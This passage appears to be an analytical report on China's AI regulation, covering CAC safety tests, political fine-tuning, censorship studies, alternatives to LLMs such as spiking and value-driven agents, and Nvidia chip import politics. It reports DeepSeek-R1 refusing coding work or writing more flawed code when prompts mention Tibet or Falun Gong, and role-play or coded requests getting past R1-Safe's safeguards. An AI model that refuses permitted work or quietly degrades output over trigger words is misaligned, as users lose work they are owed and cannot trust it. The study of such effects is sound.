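A statistically precise score is of limited value if the questions are easy, and companies submit their own test questions with the application. A bank of 2,000 easy questions would produce a much higher score than 2,000 hard ones. The standard limits the choice by requiring at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the others, and the company must update the bank at least once a month. Even so, a 90% score at one company may not mean the same as a 90% score at another. As a check, officials run their own tests through the trial accounts. These tests may be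 harder because companies do not know the questions in advance.

### Why a model cannot refuse everything

The 5% ceiling on needless refusals is meant to stop developers from avoiding most political trouble by making their chatbots refuse any question that mentions China's government. The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. On the minimum sample of 300 questions, the model can refuse no more than 15.

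A general chatbot therefore has to explain, in acceptable terms, how the National People's Congress works, but it should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. Questions about real events are harder when the official account is thin or disputed, because both a frank answer and a refusal could count against the model. The safest way to pass is a bland answer that repeats the official position. The two refusal tests favor models that discuss politics in the way officials prefer, which takes more training than making a model refuse all political questions.

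If a specialised model, such as one for industrial maintenance, doesn't need to answer questions about history, its developer can leave them out of the bank of questions to answer, but must then add them to the bank of questions to refuse.

### How developers comply

To comply, a developer must sample a website or other source before collecting training data from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The developer samples the data again after collection, then filters all of it with keywords, human spot checks and classification models, which sort text into categories. Officials take a broad view of what is unhealthy. The US research centre CSET, which translated a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the standard's definition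 of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

The 2024 document also included an instruction not to train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, it would have excluded much of the foreign internet, a serious loss for a model that has to compete with American ones. The national standard's rules on data sources omit this instruction but keep a vaguer one to combine foreign and domestic data reasonably. This looks like a real concession, although no public evidence shows how strictly anyone enforced the earlier version.

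A model can still learn about forbidden subjects from filtered data. A dataset can pass the human check with 4% unacceptable material, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Developers therefore also use fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, to change how the model responds. People label examples of safe and unsafe answers, and at least one reviewer has to approve every example used for safety training. The standard also suggests that developers collect questions that lead the model to give unsafe answers, train the model on them and test it again. This is sensible, but a company that reuses those questions in its formal assessment will get a score that overstates the model's safety.

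The last layer is software outside the model. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and has to update it every week. It must also screen what users type, and should suspend service for anyone who keeps entering forbidden material, under rules announced in advance. The 2024 document went further and called for providers to check the user's input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. External filters are easy to change, which is useful when a scandal suddenly creates new forbidden words.

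But an external filter cannot help a model pass the main test, because the 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to put the political training into the weights. A foreign user who downloads an open-weight model gets that fine-tuning, but not the company's keyword filter.

Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government, according to a China Media Project study cited in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026). Removing the pro-Party bias from a Chinese model requires retraining its weights, which takes skill and an interest in the problem. Some companies have tried this with DeepSeek's models, sometimes without success, and others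 have not tried.

### After launch

Once a service is public, its provider must monitor what goes into the model, employ enough moderators for the size of the service, handle complaints, and reassess the model after an important update. According to Bit Wise, the CAC also seems to stay in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. For a developer that updates its model every few weeks, reassessments could take more work than the original assessment, depending on which updates count as important.

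Phones need separate rules because a model that runs on the device can work without an internet connection. The standard requires a safety log and an on-device keyword filter that the provider updates whenever the phone goes online. Seven on-device services completed filing in July and August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI applications, it dealt with over 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 filed services and 598 registered applications at the end of June, so the CAC acted against almost nine times as many products as it had approved. Many of the products it acted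 against were probably small applications whose makers had never applied, so the approval system seems to cover the large developers much better than the rest of the market.

Even the large developers may not follow every provision. In its introduction to the national standard, CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Requirements on training data are especially hard to check. An official with a test account can ask a model about Tiananmen in a minute, but must rely largely on the company's records to confirm that people sampled 4,000 items from each type of data.

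Two newer sets of rules add to these duties. Since 1 September 2025, the labelling standard GB 45438-2025 has required explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which software can read in a file's data. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. Under these rules, the regulator is concerned with how attached users become to a chatbot as well as what it tells them about politics. One such service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

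### What political training does to the models

Political training can make a model less informative about China, and this effect is well documented. The evidence that it can also make a model worse at unrelated work is thin, though that effect matters more for competition with American developers.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper in PNAS Nexus. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. The 36% rate does not mean that DeepSeek broke the 5% ceiling, because Pan and Xu chose sensitive questions, some of which officials would want a model to refuse. Some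 of the inaccuracy could also come from censored training text, without deliberate intervention by the developer. Several of the models Pan and Xu tested are now generations old.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, found in September 2025 that three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. If that holds for other models, developers may be concentrating their political training on the language Chinese regulators are most likely to use. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its count depends on what its evaluators class as misleading, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's. Wang also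 cites three European assessments that found distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the effect may extend beyond Chinese domestic politics.

These studies measure censorship, but they cannot show whether it makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on technical benchmarks, but the models also differed in computing power, data and training methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of censorship.

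CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, came closer to testing this in 2025, when it gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks and varied the political details in the prompt. When the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 refused to write the code in 45% of cases when the customer was the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so the filters in DeepSeek's own app cannot explain the results.

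CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to satisfy Chinese rules might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its programming. The company acknowledged that this is a hypothesis, and the experiment had no version of R1 without political training for comparison. The effect also depended on trigger words that seldom appear in programming work, so a developer in Brazil who asks R1 for a payroll system would see the 19% rate. The problem is more serious for customers who do work on Tibet or for Falun Gong, because a flaw in code is harder to notice than a refusal. DeepSeek has released newer models since R1 came out in January 2025, so the figures may no longer apply.

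The most direct claim about lost capability comes from developers with an interest in reporting a small loss. In September 2025 Reuters reported on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University had retrained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei claimed that the model resisted nearly 100% of common harmful requests, including politically sensitive ones, while losing less than 1% of R1's performance. Its success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei put the model's overall defence rate at 83%, which it said was 8 to 15 percentage points better than R1 and a large Qwen model on the same tests.

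If the figure of less than 1% is right, adding content controls to a finished model barely reduces its performance. But R1 had already gone through DeepSeek's own political training, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding more. Measuring the full effect would require two models built with the same starting data and computing power, only one of which had its data filtered and its answers adjusted for Chinese regulators. No developer has published such a pair. The added controls were also limited, since the 40% figure means that a determined user could still get forbidden answers most of the time. Making the model resist disguised requests might take much more training, which could further reduce its performance on ordinary requests.

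Compliance also takes time and staff. Developers have to write the test questions, label the examples, maintain the keyword lists and deal with the provincial office. The Carnegie Endowment considers TC260's requirements highly burdensome, although they gave developers a clearer route to approval than the law alone. A large company such as Alibaba can spread this work over many products, while a start-up has to do much of it for its first chatbot. Bit Wise thought the hurdles might lead some companies to focus on business customers, or to launch abroad while they waited for approval at home. There are no official figures on how long they wait. For a start-up whose model competitors may overtake within months, several extra rounds of testing could matter more than a 1% loss on a benchmark.

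## State-backed alternatives to large language models

Developers impose much of the political control over a Chinese LLM late, by retraining a network that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Some prominent Chinese scientists want to build a different kind of AI, and the state funds part of their work. They are developing agents that act on a built-in set of values, networks that imitate the signals of biological neurons, and robots that learn by acting in the physical world. They present these systems as routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks.

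*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., CSET, 2025) suggests that Chinese officials support research on alternatives to LLMs partly because the resulting systems would be easier to control. If so, China might avoid some of the conflict between control and capability, because a system built with the values officials want would need less correction later.

### Doubts about LLMs, and how they have aged

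Hannas and colleagues collected public statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that LLMs can reach AGI on their own. The bluntest critic is Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), who compares China's progress with LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun are closer to the mainstream and want to add to LLMs. Tang founded the company now called Z.AI, which sells LLMs. He thinks that bigger models will keep improving but that human-level AI also needs a body. Huang, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine LLMs with brain-inspired and embodied systems.

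The report also reviews 63 research papers and lists 24 of them as examples of Chinese work on the weaknesses of LLMs. The list is weaker evidence of a search for alternatives than it appears, because several of the papers are about making LLMs work better, for example by fine-tuning them more efficiently or adapting them to specialised fields. A small group of Beijing institutions also accounts for 76% of the affiliations on the list, so it provides little evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

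Later results have undercut the report's technical case against LLMs. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge. They cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 80% and the best AI systems about 30%. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model the same month. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for an American LLM, according to its *Claude Opus 5*. On a newer version, which requires systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

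The claim that LLMs can't handle new problems is no longer a good enough reason to expect the alternatives to win. LLMs still make up information, however, and puzzle scores don't prove that they can reach AGI.

### Zhu Songchun's value-driven agents

According to Stokols in *China's Diverging AI Path*, the Beijing city government, the industry ministry, and Peking and Tsinghua universities set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, describes LLMs as "big data, small task" because they learn from trillions of words only to predict the next one. He wants "small data, big task" systems, which would learn from little data and be able to do almost anything.

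His answer is value-driven AI, a system that chooses its own tasks according to a set of values. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, illustrates the process with a monkey. The monkey values food, so when it is hungry it sets itself the task of getting bananas. It knows that it cannot jump two metres, so it climbs the tree. An artificial agent would likewise notice that the world falls short of its values, choose a change that would help, plan it using its understanding of cause and effect, and act.

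Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of conditions:

T = (ϕ_initial, ϕ_target), where ϕ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the world, and each function fᵢ gives the value of one feature of it, such as how full a cup is. The set ϕ contains every state in which the k chosen features have the required values. For the task of filling a cup, ϕ_initial contains every state in which the cup is empty, and ϕ_target contains every state in which it is full, regardless of where the chairs are. Features can be combined into an unlimited number of tasks. A user normally gives a chatbot its target, but a value-driven agent has to choose ϕ_target itself.

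The Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general", is the group's proposal for measuring such agents. It gives an agent six separate ratings, each from one to five, for vision, language, reasoning, motor skills, learning and values. The value scale has five dimensions, running from the agent's own survival needs to the interests of a group. Hannas and colleagues translate them as elementary self-value, advanced self-value, primary social value, advanced social value and group value.

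Assessors would test values by watching what an agent does without instructions. For example, they might put it in a room where a cup stands near the edge of a table. An agent that moves the cup without being told to shows that it values safety. This test requires the agent to act on a value, whereas the CAC tests chatbots through questions and answers. A chatbot can recite a value that has no influence on anything else it does.

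The article is a proposal and reports no scores for any agent. The institute's best-known prototype is TongTong, a simulated little girl who learns in virtual environments. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, Zhu says that TongTong has "her own value system with desires and goals", which generates plans and actions. Agents like this need elaborate virtual worlds to learn in, and *TongSIM* (2025) presents a simulator with tasks ranging from simple navigation to social interaction among several agents.

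Without scores on tests also given to LLMs, outsiders cannot tell how far behind or ahead these agents are. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls tests like the Tong Test useful tools to play with, but warns against treating them as definitive measurements, because general intelligence is not precisely defined the way temperature is.

The institute also launched a Shanghai incubator in August 2025 with a local venture capital company, according to the AI-generated summary published with Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026). Its start-ups work on proteins, 3D modelling and railway inspection, among other things. Although the incubator is meant for the era after LLMs, one of its start-ups makes RAGFlow, a tool that finds documents for an LLM to use in its answers.

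### Spiking networks at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

Brain-inspired AI copies features of biological brains, and much of the Chinese research concerns how neurons signal to each other. An artificial neuron in an ordinary LLM passes on a number every time the network runs. A biological neuron is silent most of the time. It collects charge from its inputs, fires a short pulse (a spike) when the charge reaches a threshold, and then starts again. A common simplified model describes the charge v as follows:

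vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − V·sₜ + xₜ₊₁

In this equation, x is the new input, V is the threshold and λ is the share of the charge that does not leak away. The term s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 if it has not. If nothing leaks (λ = 1), the threshold is 1 and each input is 0.4, the charge rises to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2, so the neuron fires at the third step. At the fourth step, the charge drops by 1 and gains 0.4, which brings it to 0.6. At the fifth step, it reaches 1.0 and the neuron fires a second time, after a total input of 2.0.

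Spikes could save a lot of energy, because a silent neuron needs no calculation and a spike needs only addition, which uses less energy than multiplication. But developers need special chips that do nothing until a spike arrives to get the full benefit.

Zeng Yi, who runs a laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Automation, is building a general AI platform on spiking networks. He says AI will be truly meaningful and beneficial to people only if it mirrors the structure of the human brain and the mechanisms of evolution. In 2022 his team promised to work on this for 20 years or more. The institute's director, Xu Bo, has taken a faster approach with the SpikingBrain models.

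*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), on which Xu is a corresponding author, describes a model converted from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight LLM from Alibaba. The conversion replaced Qwen's attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every word with all the words before it, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. The replacement keeps a running summary of fixed size and compares each word directly only with recent ones, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The conversion also turned the numbers that pass between neurons into counts of spikes, with a threshold that adjusts so that neurons are neither silent nor firing all the time.

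The conversion used about 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, compared with 18 trillion for the original Qwen model. It produced two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token. The table compares both with the original Qwen model, whose scores differed slightly between the two test setups. Pan and colleagues ran these tests on versions of the models that did not yet use spikes.

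| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, same setup | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B, same setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.84 | 74.21 | 73.58 | 75.31 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 71.58 | 81.73 | 78.83 | 81.50 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 69.80 | 81.60 | 78.89 | 81.68 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 43.32 | 44.04 | 42.00 | 43.56 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 70.89 | 72.81 | 73.31 | 73.37 |

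Neither model beats its parent on any of the five tests, even though the larger one has about ten times as many parameters as the smaller. But SpikingBrain-7B began answering an input of 4 million tokens more than 100 times faster than Qwen would have, though Pan and colleagues measured this on Nvidia chips and had to estimate Qwen's time from shorter inputs. The speed comes from attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. As for energy, about 69% of the possible spikes never occur, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the paper on the next version, puts the first version's theoretical saving at more than 40 times.

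The project did show that Chinese chips can train such models. Pan and colleagues ran hundreds of processors from the Chinese company MetaX stably for weeks. SpikingBrain is less impressive as an alternative to LLMs, because it still uses backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and its knowledge comes mostly from an ordinary LLM. In 2023 Xu and the neuroscientist Pu Muming had written that learning rules closer to biology could improve or even replace backpropagation.

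### Embodied AI in Beijing and Wuhan

Embodied AI learns and acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot, a car or a character in a virtual room. Its supporters argue that a system without physical experience understands little of what words mean, and that a robot gets immediate feedback on its mistakes. The physical world also supplies far more data than the internet, and robots connected to a network can share what they learn.

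Beijing has the largest concentration of embodied AI research. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counts 297 embodied AI companies in the city's Haidian district alone. In November 2023 the city opened a centre for humanoid robots, which became a joint national and local institution a year later. The centre has built the Tiangong robot, the Huisi Kaiwu software platform and a standardised dataset, RoboMIND, so that one "brain" can run on different machines. Shanghai's equivalent has a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with the same code.

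In Wuhan, two robotics-related companies and a local development zone agreed in March 2025 to create what they called the country's largest centre for collecting robot data. The city is also the starting point for a "large social simulator", intended to help reach AGI while "optimising" production and social interaction. Stokols writes that an AI institute Peking University helped to launch there in 2022 has "apparently" been developing the simulator.

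Companies, datasets and research centres show effort but don't measure how intelligent the robots are. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well Chinese developers transfer skills from simulation to the real world. They add that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots, because giving AI a body will not automatically lead to AGI.

Embodied AI usually relies on large models rather than replacing them. Chinese engineers often divide a robot's software into a "brain", which decides what to do, and a "cerebellum", which controls movement. In November 2023 the industry ministry called for robot brains based on large AI models, and the Beijing centre's platform uses large models to plan tasks. Pu Muming also expects LLMs to serve as the brains of robots. One exception is a humanoid robot from Chengdu that runs on several small models.

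### The plans and the money

On 30 May 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote general AI. Five items deal with the technology itself, and four of these cover LLM algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth calls for "exploring new paths" (新路径), including brain-inspired and embodied AI. The city thus made alternatives to LLMs an official priority within months of ChatGPT's release, but a lower one than LLMs.

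Haidian followed in April 2024 with a three-year plan for embodied AI. At the time the district had 1,300 AI companies, more than 90 of which were developing large models. In February 2025 the city government set targets for 2027 that included over 100 key technologies and about 10,000 robots in use. At the national level, Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in his annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and the Party's Central Committee named it a target for faster development that October.

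The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The plan's next sentence promotes general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries. Qian, who gives this translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, concludes that the planners now treat AGI and large models as separate tracks.

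The plan's meaning depends heavily on how one translates its term 通用人工智能. Qian reads it as AGI in the strong sense. According to a note in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a translated interview with Zhu, Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not for a system that resembles human cognition. Qian's contrast between the term and "general-purpose large models" supports the stronger reading, but the plan's word "explore" is only a weak commitment. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian describes the government as curious about AGI but not devoted to it.

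Plans rarely state how much the government will spend. Some figures exist, but they measure different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI at a Shanghai research park, 2018 | $1.5 billion | Budget |
| Further money for the same park, 2020 | $2.85 billion | Promise |
| Beijing's embodied AI industry, target for 2027 | 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) | Intended size of the industry |
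| Generative AI worldwide, 2023 | Over $36 billion | Venture capital investment |
| Zhipu (now Z.AI), May 2024 | $2.5 billion | Value of the company |

The figures for the Shanghai park come from *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021). The original budget was large, at more than half of Zhipu's value six years later, but it may include buildings and laboratories, and the money promised in 2020 may never have been paid. Beijing's 100 billion yuan, often the most eye-catching number in this field, is not a budget. Zhu's institute also receives public money. The Tong Test article acknowledges a grant from the National Key Research and Development Program but does not give the amount.

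Training compute allows a fairer comparison for one project, SpikingBrain-76B. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 12 billion × 160 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used roughly 1,700 times as much. The estimate leaves out the compute Alibaba used to train the original Qwen model, but including it would further show that the project depends on LLMs.

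### Does the state pay for these systems because it could control them?

Hannas and colleagues make their argument about control in several parts of their January 2025 report. Put together, it has four premises:

1. LLMs are opaque and resist control from above.
2. A system with explicit values would be easier to govern.
3. Officials fund the alternatives for this reason.
4. The alternatives can compete with LLMs.

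**LLMs are hard to control.** Nobody can predict what an LLM will say about Tiananmen by inspecting its billions of parameters. Developers correct bad answers in batches and hope the corrections carry over to new questions. Hannas and colleagues compare similar repairs to whack-a-mole, and cite research in which the same model judged the same moral dilemma differently in different languages. Even so, Chinese regulators have approved more than a thousand generative AI services under tests that require 90% acceptable answers. An opaque model can be controllable enough for regulators who tolerate some bad answers, but it is much less controllable when users try to trick it, as Huawei found with DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

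Zhipu founder Tang Jie and Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin helped write a 2021 paper on steering the output of language models, which is one of the report's sources on this point. They knew about the control problem by then, and their companies still became two of China's leading LLM developers.

The most attractive part of the argument is that explicit values would make AI easier to govern. Suppose that a household robot scores each action on safety, weighted 0.7, and obedience, weighted 0.3. A small child asks for sharp scissors. Handing them over scores −1 for safety and +1 for obedience, a total of −0.4, while doing nothing scores 0, so the robot does nothing. An inspector could find and read these weights more easily than any setting in an LLM, and an official could change them. If the official swapped them, the total would rise to +0.4 and the robot would hand over the scissors.

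But the robot also has to recognise that the person is a child and that scissors are dangerous. It would probably use a neural network for this, which would be as opaque as an LLM. The robot's values may be opaque too, because Peng and colleagues allow an agent to learn them from examples of human preferences instead of having them written down. Brain-inspired and embodied systems often have no explicit values to inspect, and a spiking version of Qwen is as hard to interpret as the original.

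Autonomy is a bigger problem. Zhu requires an agent to generate its own tasks, whereas a chatbot mostly waits for a question. Peng and colleagues use the scissors example to suggest that a good agent should not simply obey, but an agent that can refuse a child's request can also refuse an official's. They see the danger and call for separate systems to regulate and constrain the tasks that a value-driven AGI sets itself. Those systems would be unnecessary if the agent's values were enough to keep it under control.

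Testing would also become harder. The CAC can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, but Peng and colleagues admit that assessors could test an agent on only a finite sample of its unlimited tasks. Some Chinese researchers want embodied systems to keep updating their own models from experience. A robot that did this would gradually become different from the one officials had approved.

It is also unclear whose values the agent would have. Hannas and colleagues imagine a general AI with "socialist Party values" that reinforces state ideology, "potentially forever". Zhu says that an understanding of human values determines whether large models are safe to use in areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods. But the Tong Test takes its values from Western psychology, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and calls for AGI to follow the values of human society instead of those of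 "specific individuals or organizations". Taken literally, that would exclude the Party's values. Officials could substitute other values, and Zhu, who sits on a national political advisory body, might not object.

Hannas and colleagues write that pragmatism "likely also motivates" official support for AI that avoids the uncontrollability of large statistical models. The official documents they cite, the 2023 rules on generative AI and the standards committee's safety requirements, show that officials worried about LLMs, but not that this worry led them to fund alternatives.

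The best official evidence that worry about opaque models motivates state support for alternatives may be a call for proposals on "explainable, generalizable" AI, which the National Natural Science Foundation issued in January 2025. Officials with that worry would want explainable models, but hospitals would want them too, and the call also emphasised learning and decision-making in complex physical environments.

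Chinese state funding for brain-inspired research began before today's LLMs, so concern about LLMs cannot explain why it started, though it may have helped to sustain it. Hannas and Chang trace Chinese efforts to combine neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999, and the government made brain science a research priority in 2006. It approved the 15-year China Brain Project in March 2016, the year before Google engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

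Industrial policy explains much of the support for embodied AI. China has more than half of the world's industrial robots, and its leaders were already promoting smart manufacturing in 2015. Qian adds that officials probably hope robots will make up for a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. Local governments have their own reasons. A former Baidu planner told Stokols that one Beijing district wanted to attract carmakers and needed a way to subsidise Baidu's self-driving business. The district could not buy the cars, so it bought software and computing equipment.

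A shortage of advanced chips is another reason to seek a different route to AGI. If intelligence comes from contact with the physical world, China's factories become an advantage and its chip supply matters less. In the interview that CSET translated, Zhu complains that an American "narrative" presents data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers for other countries, and he calls for independence of thought (思想自主) in Chinese science. That independence is closer to 自主可控, freedom from foreign dependence, than to control over AI's output or behavior. Pan and colleagues give similar reasons for SpikingBrain, citing efficiency and training without Nvidia hardware.

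Scientists also lobby for their own fields. In April 2025, the AI professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo study session at which Xi called for an independent and controllable AI system. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world. Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories interpret the AI Plus plan creatively to justify research on AGI. Researchers may therefore have won some of the funding by persuading officials who had more practical uses in mind.

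Officials may want the Wuhan simulator as a tool for controlling people, which would give them a reason to pay for it even if the simulator itself were no easier to control than an LLM. Stokols sees it as part of a long tradition of using systems theory to manage society, which goes back to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and includes the "city brains" that adjust traffic lights.

So far there is little sign that the alternatives can compete with LLMs. SpikingBrain falls short of the small LLM it came from, and the Tong Test has no published scores to compare. China's strongest models are still LLMs. In September 2026 Xiaomi cited scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Qian reports that Z.AI, Moonshot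 and their competitor MiniMax are investing more in programming agents, which are built on LLMs. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI already wrote 80% of its new code.

Hannas and colleagues think that patient state support could pay off eventually, as it did with solar panels, where China now makes at least 75% of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked when the government decided to back them, and the challenge was to make them cheaper and better. Nobody has yet shown that a value-driven agent or a spiking network can do the work of a leading LLM at any price. Robots are more comparable to solar panels, because they already work in factories and China is good at making them. If Chinese robots succeed using large models to control them, though, officials will still have to control those models.

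## Control over chips and computing power

China's leading AI developers are training LLMs and want Nvidia hardware to do it, although brain-inspired AI and robotics may one day reduce the country's need for advanced chips. Since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged these developers from buying Nvidia hardware, even when the US government was willing to allow sales. By November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

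The government wants companies to use Chinese chips mainly for supply independence, the 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") that Xi called for in April 2025. A company that trains its models on Nvidia chips needs US government permission for each new generation, and US policy has changed several times. Chinese officials have also raised security concerns. In August 2025, *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a government security review of Nvidia's processors, during which officials urged companies to buy Chinese ones.

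Chinese chipmakers also need customers, both for revenue and because engineers find faults in hardware and software only by using them. But no developer wants to use a worse chip for the benefit of the industry while its competitors train on Nvidia chips. Government pressure can overcome this by making all developers switch at about the same time.

### From the H20 to the H200

Officials began with informal pressure, encouraging DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors after the company released R1 in January 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

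That summer the dispute was over the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Washington licensed sales to China in August in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing moved to restrict purchases after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States did not sell China even its third-best technology, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese officials asked companies to justify their H20 orders, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. They also warned companies against using the chip, citing its security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

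The government took firmer measures in autumn 2025. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. In November Reuters reported that government guidance required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The guidance guarantees customers for Huawei and its domestic competitors but does not apply to privately funded data centres, while the customs checks affect every importer.

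In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Chinese government has allowed in only small quantities. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model. This rule was more practical than a complete ban because it reserved the imported chips for training, the work that Chinese chips do worst.

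### What each government allowed in late 2026

US export controls have caused China's shortage of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but for the H200, the Chinese government has been at least as much of an obstacle as those controls.

| Nvidia product | Washington's position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell generation) | No exports to China | No legal imports to decide on; smugglers have brought some in |
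| H200 (older Hopper generation) | Case-by-case licences since January 2026; ten approved buyers | Import approval required; small quantities allowed, large-scale imports withheld |
| RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card | Complies with export rules | Import approval required for compliant chips |

The US allows H200 sales to China only under strict conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists a cap on shipments at 50% of the quantity sold to US customers, independent testing in the US, and a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the US on their way to China.

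On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume. But China had already largely refused H200 deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, each chip would have cost $4,000, which is implausibly low. Either customers paid for most of the stockpile in other quarters, Nvidia had not yet booked the sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

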